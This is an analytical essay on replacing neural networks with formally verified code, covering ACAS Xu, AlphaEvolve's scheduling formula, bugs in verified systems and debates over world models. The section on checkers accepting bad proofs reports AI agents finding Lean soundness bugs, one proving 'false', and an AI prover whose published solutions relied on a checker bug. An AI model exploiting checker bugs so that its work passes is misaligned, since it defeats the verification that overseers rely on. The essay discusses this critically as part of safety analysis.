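Bhattacharjee and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, certifying networks whose weights were derived from a specification. They proved 12 of their 15 networks exact on every input in a stated range. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for 30 new specifications, with randomly generated details so that it could not have seen the answers. They certified 25 of these networks as exact, and the other five, which calculated taxes, were within 11 cents of the correct amount at every whole dollar tested.

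Some networks could be certified without trying every input. One network tests 16-digit card numbers with the Luhn checksum, which turns each digit into a value from 0 to 9 and adds them up. There are 10¹⁶ possible numbers but only 145 possible totals, from 0 to 144. The network's hidden units depend only on the total, so the certificate took a tenth of a second. The pump's network had 10¹⁸ possible inputs, and nobody knew a similar way to reduce the number of cases.

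Ordinary tests can catch some mistakes in a written network. In a network that calculates the day of the week, the model wrote one constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every answer wrong by a day. Tests showed that the network was wrong. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately changed single weights, tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that broke a network, all of which the certificates caught.

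A proof can therefore cover a network as well as ordinary code, provided the network has a structure that the proof can use. The author of these networks built in such a structure by using small whole numbers or short fractions for most weights and keeping few units active. Training rarely produces a structure like this. Gradient descent also failed to learn the Luhn checksum, and the trained networks still did no better than guessing after 10 million examples. When people can state a rule exactly, writing the solution can thus work better than training, even if the solution has to be a network.

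This success is also of the first kind, since each certified network implements a rule that someone had fully specified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't certify any transformers, or any tasks that lack an exact mathematical answer. They think written networks could be useful on chips that run only networks, or inside models that combine exact parts with learned ones.

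## When engineers chose between code and a network

Engineers who choose between code and a network care about memory, speed and ease of repair as well as proof. For example, researchers working on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, replaced an explicit table of scores with neural networks to save memory. But Google preferred a formula of a few lines to a network when it wanted to fit more jobs into its data centres.

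### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu gives an aircraft one of five pieces of advice: turn left or right, either gently or sharply, or carry on because there is no conflict. The advice depends on the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of both, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice.

The designers used dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from possible outcomes, to score each piece of advice in advance for a huge number of situations. They stored the scores in a table. In flight, the computer rounds its measurements to the nearest situation in the table and picks the advice with the best score.

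*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version of the table with 120 million situations and 600 million scores. This version took up over 2 gigabytes, even after the designers had thinned it by a factor of 180. Any modern computer can hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 megabytes would fit the older, certified computers.

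The engineers first tried decision trees. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of situations. A network with about 600,000 parameters took 2.4 megabytes and differed in 2%. It took 50 times as long as the table to give advice, so they divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to lost separation. Only one of these runs at a time, which made them about as fast as the table.

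In ten million simulated encounters, aircraft came dangerously close in 1.451 per 10,000 with the networks and 1.472 per 10,000 with the table. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,451 cases against 1,472, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The networks also gave fewer alerts, but they reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.1% of encounters against 2.7%. Julian and colleagues think the networks sometimes did better because their output changes smoothly between situations, while the table jumps from one entry to the next.

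The networks were harder to adjust than the table. The designers of ACAS Xu tune its behaviour by adding penalties to the scores, for example to stop the system from ending a sharp turn too early. The same penalties had much less effect on the networks, because training had widened the gap between the best advice and the second best. Julian and colleagues had to retrain the networks to account for the penalties.

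### What researchers proved about the networks

Simulations can miss rare faults, so researchers also tried to prove properties of the networks. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verification tool of that name, reports on ten properties of a set of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU units each. Two of the properties require that a network never output "no conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft straight ahead. Both held for all 42 networks tested.

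Four more properties held, but the researchers checked each on only one network. A seventh held for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. An eighth failed on 35 of 36 networks, though the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. A ninth failed on the only network they tried, and the tool timed out on the tenth property. The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Because the tool rounds its own calculations, its answers are not guaranteed to be right.

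None of these properties requires the networks to give the same advice as the table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared the two for five of the 45 networks. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of situations where it reports no conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it orders a turn. A high average agreement can hide these errors because most situations call for no turn.

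However, the comparison may overstate the harm done by compression. Boniol and colleagues used tables that cover about 450 million situations in total, while the 2018 table covered 120 million. The networks therefore probably learned from an earlier version, and some of the disagreement may come from changes to the tables. Julian and colleagues' single large network reproduced 90% to 94% of the turning advice in the table it had learned from.

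### Keeping the table, or compressing it exactly

Some engineers have proposed a hybrid that keeps part of the table as a "safety net". They find the situations in which the networks are unreliable and store the table's entries for those. In flight, the computer uses the stored entries there and the networks everywhere else. Boniol and colleagues cite about 65 megabytes for a design that covers only part of the problem. If each of the five possible previous pieces of advice needs that much, the total is at least 325 megabytes, far above the 120 that Julian and colleagues were aiming for.

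Boniol and colleagues went back to code. They converted the tables into binary decision diagrams. A decision diagram resembles a decision tree, but where two branches continue in the same way, it stores the continuation only once. The advice is usually the same in neighbouring situations, so many branches can merge. They generated about 1.5 million lines of C from the diagrams, then proved that the program agrees with the tables by comparing its advice with every entry.

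| Form | Memory for all five previous pieces of advice | Agreement with the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 4,720 MB | exact |
| 45 networks | 2.4 MB | partial |
| Networks with a safety net | probably 325 MB or more | exact where the net applies |
| C program | 12 MB | exact |

On average, the program also ran faster than the networks on a desktop computer and four small boards. The timings may be unreliable, though, because the shortest one for a network is nine billionths of a second, too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications it has to do.

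The diagrams made it practical to check the ten properties from *Reluplex* on the complete tables. Four failed for at least one table, so engineers have to decide whether the tables or the properties are wrong. Two of the four concern the scores, which the diagrams do not store, so Boniol and colleagues must have adapted those two properties. Another property requires that if the aircraft are far apart in height and the system has just advised a gentle left turn, it either keeps that advice or ends the alert. This property holds for the table but failed on the network tested in 2017, so the network may have introduced a fault.

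The C program is seriously limited because it can handle only one other aircraft. It stores only the best advice, but ACAS Xu needs the scores to combine its advice about several approaching aircraft. The networks keep the scores, so they can handle such encounters. Adding the scores to the program would make it much larger. The decision trees of 2018 also had to reproduce the scores, which may help explain why they did so badly.

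Both the networks and the C program are research proposals. Boniol and colleagues describe the tables as the certified logic used in operation.

### AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula

Borg, the scheduling software in Google's data centres, decides which machine gets each job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half of its processors are idle. To reduce this waste, Google used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. The search started from Google's existing rule for ranking machines, and a simulator scored the candidates on past workloads.

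The white paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the resulting rule in full. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to at least 2, and they reach this minimum when c equals m, so they favour machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate.

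Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.125, and the score is −4.875. The job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have taken half of the free processors but only an eighth of the free memory, which might have left memory with no processors to use it.

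The formula beat the old rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Later measurements showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025, it had been in use for over a year, according to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system.

Google considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a network. According to the white paper, Google chose AlphaEvolve instead because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The paper gives no figures for the network, so outsiders can't tell how much better the code performed or how much effort went into the network.

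Other scheduling research makes Google's practical reasons plausible. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) identifies lack of interpretability as a key hurdle for networks that schedule supercomputer jobs, and converts such a network into a decision tree. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) describes a significant gap to close before anyone can deploy schedulers trained by reinforcement learning.

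### Tested, not formally verified

The white paper reports tests and measurements of Google's scheduling formula but no formal proof. It calls the scheduling decisions "effectively correct by construction" because the formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad formula could therefore waste capacity but not overload a machine. This argument relies on Borg's check being correct, and the white paper reports no proof of that. The warehouse program CGAR separates proposing from checking in the same way.

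Some properties of the formula would be easy to prove, for example that the score is always below −2 if c and m are above zero. If a job requested no memory, m would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, so a specification would have to exclude such jobs. But no proof about the formula could establish the 0.7% gain, because the gain depends on which jobs people submit.

Google applied stricter checks to some other AlphaEvolve results where a mistake could have produced wrong answers. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for a calculation inside transformers, Google first compared the old and new versions on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. A change to a chip circuit also had to pass verification.

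AlphaEvolve also found a short rule for deciding when a compiler should copy a function's code into the place that calls it. The rule had 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the handwritten version, and made programs smaller, according to a presentation on the website of LLVM (2025), a compiler project.

### What favoured code and what favoured a network

The most important difference between the two cases is that scheduling had a short rule. Google's formula uses four numbers and fewer than ten arithmetic operations. For ACAS Xu, nobody has published a similarly short rule that gives the same advice, and the exact program has 1.5 million lines.

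A short rule is also much easier to debug. If a job goes to an unexpected machine, an engineer can recalculate the scores by hand and change one term. The ACAS Xu program, at 1.5 million lines, is too long for anyone to read, but software can search it for every situation in which its advice breaks a stated rule, and an engineer can correct the table entry responsible. Local corrections are harder to make in a network. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from their large network, the advice changed in scattered places throughout its range.

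In 2018, the ACAS Xu networks had a memory advantage because the alternatives were a 2-gigabyte table and inaccurate decision trees. The 12-megabyte program removes that advantage for encounters with one other aircraft, since it also fits within 120 megabytes. For encounters with several aircraft, the networks are still far smaller than anything else that provides the scores.

Code was faster in both cases. For each piece of advice it evaluates, the ACAS Xu program makes at most 30 yes-or-no checks on the situation, which is much less work than a network's 13,000 multiplications.

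Neither case fully tests replacing a network with code extracted from it. The ACAS Xu networks imitated a table that people already had, so there was no hidden knowledge to extract. Google's formula came from a language model and a simulator, not from a network that had learned to schedule jobs. Engineers could also judge the result well in both cases, by comparing it with the table for ACAS Xu and by measuring wasted capacity at Google.

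### The competitiveness objection

If Google's account is right, it gave up no performance by choosing code. The competitiveness objection concerns tasks where verified code performs worse than a network or becomes available later. Tegmark and Omohundro's premise that verified code need not perform worse would answer the performance part of this objection, but the evidence supports the premise only for some tasks.

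In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes the objection from inside the field. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing programs, and supports formal verification as one method among several. But he does not expect explicit software to outperform machine learning "at the things machine learning is best at". He would happily use software where it performs better, but people would still use networks for everything else, and somebody would have to deal with the risks.

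Hatfield-Dodds also claims that "tool AI", which answers questions or solves problems without acting on its own, is unstable. He points out that a user could turn such a tool into an agent with a few lines of code, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and carrying out each answer.

This argument applies to general systems that can answer almost any question, including the powerful AI that Tegmark and Omohundro want to use for writing code and proofs. It does not apply to every verified program. Google's scheduling formula, for example, cannot explain how to rob a bank, and running it in a loop only schedules more jobs. Even if every deployed program were narrow and verified, the company that produced them would still own a general system and could profit from using it directly.

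Extraction and proof also make every release slower and more expensive. If two companies each train a better network every six months, and one releases it at once while the other spends three more months extracting a program and proving it safe, the second company's customers are always three months behind. If better networks take longer to extract, say five months and then eight, the gap grows until the second company has to skip releases.

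AI can shorten the delay, as the four-week proof for Signal suggests, though the program already existed there. The blog Bayesian Investor points out another drawback. If developers may not run a network until they have proved it safe, they can't test it to find out why a proof failed.

Code can also save time. Google said it used the formula partly because it was easy to debug and deploy, and these advantages last as long as the program is in service. Verified code is therefore most competitive in systems that stay in use for years and are expensive to repair, and least so where customers expect a much better model every few months.

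### How much work can people specify?

The objection also depends on how much valuable work people can specify formally, and nobody seems to have a reliable estimate. Counting only tasks with a complete specification would understate the amount, because verified code can also be useful when the specification rules out dangerous behavior and a separate measure tracks how well the code performs. Google, for example, could not specify a perfect schedule, but it could specify that no machine may be overloaded and measure how much capacity the formula saved.

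Omohundro has replied to Hatfield-Dodds that nobody needs to give up machine learning. He argues that a powerful AI that accepts only formal specifications, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem people want solved just as well. This is convincing for a railway timetable, which has to obey explicit constraints, but much less so for a letter to a grieving friend. People plainly want help with such letters too, and his argument depends on their being able to specify formally what they want.

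He takes the danger of turning tools into agents seriously, and wants infrastructure that blocks harmful actions no matter which system attempts them. He thinks this would be easier if powerful AI needed enormous data centres, which governments could regulate. But he worries that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause serious harm.

Another of their disagreements shows how narrowing a specification can make it feasible. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered with his gatekeeper for DNA machines, which only checks orders against a list approved by experts. The 2023 paper had also asked for designs that were "provably safe for humans", so the objection had some basis in the text. The gatekeeper is certainly feasible, but a laboratory with a harmless new sequence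 would have to wait for the experts to approve it, while a competitor without a gatekeeper could start at once.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 position paper with Dalrymple and others, does not think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

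She thinks the approach suits areas that science understands well and that are not too chaotic, such as electricity grids, supply chains and research and development processes. She says the methods are already useful, or soon could be, in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, and she hopes to use them to secure software and screen DNA. Each application would be narrow, but she expects a general method for producing them to cover many areas.

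Most of this list fits her criteria, but autonomous vehicles are a doubtful case. A car in a city has to deal with individual pedestrians and drivers. Rail traffic is a better fit because trains follow known tracks and signals.

After her concession, the competitiveness objection still applies to general-purpose language models, which companies sell largely as chatbots and assistants. A program that replaced such a model would also have to store a vast number of facts. The objection is weaker for railways and aircraft, where regulators can keep uncertified products off the market. ACAS Xu researchers redesigned their software to fit certified computers because they could not ignore certification.

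### Admitting only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro would deal with competition by making it impossible to deploy unproven code. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that the hardware runs only code with a proof, and the requirements would depend on the risk. A company could not gain an advantage by skipping the proof, because its program would not run.

Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. Next would come the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them, and their suppliers. Controlling these chips would also make it possible to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this could be very expensive, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world's annual output at the time was about $105 trillion.

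Tegmark and Omohundro compare the rule to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a medicine. As with drug approval, a costly requirement need not ruin the companies that obey it, because their competitors face the same cost. But drug regulators accept evidence from trials on a sample of patients, and they could approve almost nothing if they demanded a mathematical proof of safety. A drug regulator can also work within one country, while Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards.

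All the countries that can make or obtain advanced chips would therefore first have to agree. A country that refused could run networks the others had banned, and would gain most in tasks for which no verified program exists. Governments would also have to decide what to do about the powerful chips already in use, which have no built-in proof checker.

Ammann argues that proofs could make such an agreement easier to keep. Governments that don't trust one another could check a proof independently, perhaps without seeing the secret details of the system. This would help with the hardware that countries declare, but inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips, because a proof about one data centre does not rule out another elsewhere.

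Governments would also need a policy on training. Tegmark and Omohundro want networks to discover the algorithms, but a network has to run during training, before anyone can extract a program from it. Bayesian Investor points out that this seems to conflict with hardware that runs only proven code. One solution would be to prove that nothing can leave the training computers without going through a safety check. Some institution would then control powerful unproven networks that nobody else may run, and the public would have to trust that institution not to use them for its own ends.

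Voters and companies would have to accept losing popular products. If the rule applied to today's chatbots, companies would have to withdraw them, because nobody can write the necessary specification. If governments exempted chatbots or set very weak requirements for them, unproven networks would remain in use where competition between AI companies is strongest. Bayesian Investor guesses that requiring proofs for advanced GPUs would pause AI progress for between one and ten years. He gives the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk if the world coordinated to require it, but finds it hard to see how that would happen.

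Tegmark and Omohundro see little sign that the AI regulations governments were drafting in 2023 could withstand competitive pressure. Their own rule would face much more pressure, because it would require rival governments to give up working systems before verified replacements exist.

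## Verified programs that still failed

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only code with a proof, so it matters how verified code has failed. Researchers have searched verified software for bugs several times and found some every time. Most of the bugs were in the code, tools and assumptions around the verified part.

### Bugs around the proven code

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so the service survives if one crashes. All three were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

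"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proven code to the computer network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The proofs covered the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data, and the study found no bugs in them. In four unverified systems, developers had confirmed 12 protocol bugs within one year, although those systems do more and have many more users.

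Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Verdi's server assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Verdi also saved a snapshot every 1,000 events but erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data.

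One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from proven code. When a server fell behind the others, a function listed the entries the server had missed, calling itself once for each entry and using a little more memory each time. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory. The proof didn't cover how much memory the function needed.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, had similar failures. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yang and colleagues, who fed random programs to 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Six of the CompCert bugs made it silently produce a wrong program. In C, for example, the comparison −1 <= (1 && x) is always true, because the right-hand side is 0 or 1, but CompCert compiled it as false. All six bugs were in the front end, which had no proof.

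Two other failures occurred because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out the size limit on a number inside one instruction. The compiler could so write −44,432 into a 16-bit field whose minimum is −32,768. The proof was correct for the processor as described, but the description differed slightly from the real processor. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

Six processor-years of testing found no bugs in CompCert's proven optimisation stages, while every other compiler tested had bugs in the corresponding stages.

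In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar test of this code, in which a Claude agent attacked it without knowing that it had proofs. The agent used fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of distorted inputs. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

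The first bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger sums wrap around to start again from zero. If a file gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more than that into them, an error that attackers often exploit. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

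*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a mismatch in byte order between versions of the code, caused decryption failures in Signal. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal's core assumes that the low-level cryptographic components are correct, and this bug violated an assumption of that kind.

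Cryspen, which develops libcrux, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it has not yet verified all of the code. Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, reports in *The Verification Facade* (2026) that it had documented 16 vulnerabilities across six related projects by April. Some came from wrong specifications or false proofs rather than from unverified code.

### When the checker accepts a bad proof

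An untrusted AI can safely write proofs only if the checker rejects every invalid one. Fonseca and colleagues found that IronFleet's tools could accept any program if the solver, Z3, crashed. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, read Dafny's output to determine whether a program had passed verification. Dafny reported the crash in a second message, but NuBuild read only the first, so it reported success even for a program containing a false assertion.

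Fonseca and colleagues noticed the fault in NuBuild because the copy of Z3 supplied with IronFleet came with incompatible libraries and couldn't start. The fix was to check for the crash message first.

In 2017, the serious tool bugs were all outside the core that reasons about proofs, but some recent bugs have been inside it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's kernel, the core that checks each proof. Developers found it with help from an OpenAI model and fixed it in version 4.32.1. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness bugs, which let Lean accept invalid proofs. AI systems had found these by deliberately attacking Lean. An OpenAI agent used one of them to write two different proofs of "false", and the same method could have "proved" any program safe.

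*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, claims that Lean accepted an AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. It attributes the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" to the mathematician Terence Tao.

An AI can also exploit a bug without anyone asking it to attack the checker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older bug that let one Lean command report success even though the kernel had never checked the result. At least three published solutions by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Training that rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts also rewards it for exploiting bugs in the checker.

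Developers can reduce this risk by using the Lean community's stricter evaluator, which rejects unusual assumptions and risky commands. One of the forbidden commands lets Lean settle a question by running compiled code, which means people have to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Running each proof through several independently written checkers would also help, because a false proof would have to pass all of them. The Metamath checker is only 300 lines long, which leaves little room for bugs. But Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has to work against hostile AGIs, which would search for these bugs much harder than today's models do.

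A proof can pass a sound checker and still be about the wrong program. Libcrux's developers use a tool called Hax to translate Rust code into F*, a proof language, and then prove theorems about the translation. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi identifies three kinds of mismatch between the Rust code and its translation, including translation steps that distort what the code does. AlphaProof Code avoided this problem for Signal by proving theorems about the compiled program itself.

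### From what people want to what happens

Hatfield-Dodds describes verification as having four layers, from top to bottom: properties, which are things that should always or never be true; the specification, which describes what the system does; the implementation, which does it; and reality. He thinks each gap between neighbouring layers causes substantial difficulty for formal methods.

A proof shows that the implementation meets its specification. Faulty tools, such as NuBuild, or a bad translation can undermine that guarantee. The implementation also relies on things outside the proof, such as disks, networks, processors and Lean's runtime. Eleven of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in the code that handles such dependencies.

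When people turn the properties they want into a specification, they may leave something out. For example, lean-zip's theorem about compressing and decompressing would also hold for a program that copied its input unchanged, so the theorem by itself doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller.

Fonseca and colleagues explain why the proven parts did so well despite these gaps. A single programming mistake can make ordinary software fail, but a verified component fails only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier also hides the mistake in the code, and such a matching pair is much rarer than a single mistake.

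The protection from proving a program against a specification depends on mistakes in the two being fairly independent. If one AI model writes both, a single misunderstanding can put the same mistake in each, and the proof will still succeed. People can restore some independence by checking the specification against what they actually want.

### Losing what the specification leaves out

One of the two specification bugs is especially relevant to replacing a neural network with extracted code. If a client gets no reply from a server, it sends its request again, so the server may receive the same request twice. A server that acted on both could make the same bank transfer twice. IronFleet's code ignored repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to.

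Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this useful feature, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to leave a counter at any value. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they used a different definition of correct behaviour.

In IronFleet, the feature was in the code, and somebody had to remove it deliberately. When engineers extract a program from a network, they can lose useful behaviour without deciding to remove it or even knowing it existed.

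Suppose a hospital has a delivery cart with two distance sensors, a laser and an ultrasonic one (this example is invented). A neural network N reads both and sets the speed. The specification is that the speed never exceeds 2 metres per second. Engineers record 200,000 moments of driving and extract this program:

P = the smaller of 2 and 0.5 × a

Here a is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, as measured by the laser. P does not use the ultrasonic reading, b, because the two sensors almost always agree. The proof is one line, since the smaller of 2 and any other number is at most 2.

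The laser occasionally sticks at its maximum reading of 10 metres, as it did in 40 of the recorded moments, each time with a door 1 metre ahead. The ultrasonic sensor still read 1, and N had learned to use the lower reading, so it slowed to 0.5. P calculates 0.5 × 10 = 5 and therefore sets the speed to 2. The cart stays within the speed limit but hits the door half a second later.

The usual measures of fidelity would hide this. P matches N in 99.98% of the recorded moments, and the average difference in speed is

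40 × 1.5 / 200,000 = 0.0003 metres per second

If the engineers compare the two on 1,000 random moments, they have an 82% chance of missing all 40. They should look at the largest differences instead. These would all come from moments when the two sensors disagreed, and an engineer could easily guess why.

The engineers can then add a requirement that the speed never exceed half the smaller reading. P fails this at once, for a = 10 and b = 1. A new program fixes the problem:

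P₂ = the smallest of 2, 0.5 × a and 0.5 × b

This program also has a one-line proof. Both the program and the specification now include the network's handling of the fault, so a later change to the code can't remove it unnoticed.

Fidelity therefore matters even when the proof doesn't depend on it. Engineers can look for lost behaviour by searching for inputs on which N and P differ, without having to bound the difference. Some differences will be flaws in the network that should be left out, so somebody has to judge each one. The search can never show that nothing is missing. If the laser had not stuck during the recording, and nobody had thought to simulate it, the engineers would probably have lost the behaviour without knowing.

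Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and checks whether the proof still passes. If it does, the specification may not cover what that piece did. They tested the tool on three functions in IronFleet, trying to disable the handling of repeated requests without breaking the proof. This took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. Engineers could use the same method to find which parts of an extracted program the specification doesn't cover. But the method can't find behaviour that was lost during extraction, because that behaviour is no longer in the program. Only comparing the program with the network can reveal it, which is a good reason to keep the network for testing after the program replaces it.

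The hospital could also keep N and cap its output at 2, as the factory could with its pump. This would preserve N's handling of the stuck laser, but also any dangerous behaviour below the speed limit, such as driving slowly into people.

### The dispute over models of the world

Proving that a program never outputs a speed above a set limit is easy because the proof involves only the program. Proving that a cart it controls never hits anyone also requires a mathematical model of the brakes, floors and people. Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that nobody will soon have models good enough to support strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats.

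Dickson points out that proofs are about symbols, not physical things. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to make sure that bugs in the landing software would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

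He also doubts that anyone could collect the data that such models need. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even if a machine's design has a valid proof, its owner still has to confirm that the physical machine was built to that design and has no hidden changes.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection to the world model in the 2024 design by Dalrymple and others. He thinks it only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why.

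Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It has to allow for everything that might happen, and it may also allow for things that never will. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. Suppose that, depending on the floor, the hospital cart's brakes slow it by between 1.5 and 3 metres per second every second. The model assumes only that the figure is at least 1.5. From a speed v with braking b, the cart stops within v² / 2b, so from 2 metres per second it needs at most

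2² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.33 metres

On a good floor the cart needs only half that distance, so the guarantee holds without a detailed model of the floor. But if a cleaner has just mopped the corridor and the brakes provide only 0.5, the cart needs 4 metres. The proof then doesn't guarantee that the cart will stop in time, because the model didn't allow for braking this weak.

Ammann applies the same idea to biology. To predict how ill a virus would make someone, scientists might have to simulate a whole body. But she argues that to show it can't infect people, they only need to check whether any of its proteins could help it through the surface of a human cell. This would be far easier than simulating a body. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson notes that someone could use a gene-editing tool to insert a dangerous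 DNA sequence into cells without a virus.

Her second reply is that engineers can monitor the system while it runs and have a simple backup controller take over if the measurements differ from the model's predictions. The cart could measure its braking and slow to a crawl when the figure falls below 1.5. In one design of this kind, engineers only have to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still recover, rather than prove that the main controller is always safe. This makes the proof easier, but the warning has to come in time, and it may come too late if the cart first detects the wet floor when it brakes for a patient.

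Monitoring could also catch some of what is lost in extraction. If the engineers have thought to compare the two sensors, it is easy to detect that the laser reads 10 metres while the ultrasonic sensor reads 1. With the laser alone, a sensor stuck at 10 metres gives the same readings as a working one in an empty corridor.

Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with guaranteed safe AI they are at least written down where others can examine them. The IronFleet case supports her, because Fonseca and colleagues found the missing requirement by reading the specification. But they report that the omission was not obvious to them at first, even though they were experts looking for this kind of error.

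In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that anyone could build sound models and prove something useful with them. A model that allows for every possibility is sound, but it can't be used to prove a cart safe, because it allows for the brakes doing nothing. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound and useful model of human psychology to prove that an AI won't manipulate people.

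He also complained that advocates talk about simple, closed settings when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI when arguing that it is necessary. He asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers. A defender answered that the main papers were less than two years old and that funded projects were under way.

Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This point is weaker, since there is good reason to want both: the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is.

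He and Ammann may disagree less about feasibility than they seem to, since she doesn't expect the approach to work for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individuals do. It is feasible to build a sound and useful model of a cart's brakes or of a warehouse without people. But König and colleagues could not prove that any of their trees would balance a pole for 200 steps, even in simulation with the physics known exactly. Anyone who claims that useful guarantees are feasible for powerful AI in the open world still has to show an example.

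Replacing the network with code doesn't settle this dispute. The cart has the same brakes whether a network or a program controls it, so a wrong model of the brakes invalidates a proof about either one.

### Proving things about the network instead

Verifying the network directly would avoid the risk that extracted code loses the network's behaviour, but the network that engineers verify usually differs from the one that runs. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Hatfield-Dodds considers proofs about real numbers irrelevant for this reason.

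Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how much difference this can make. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so there is no room for 2²⁴ + 1. The computer rounds it down, and

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

In the more precise 64-bit format, the answer is 1. The order of the terms matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both formats.

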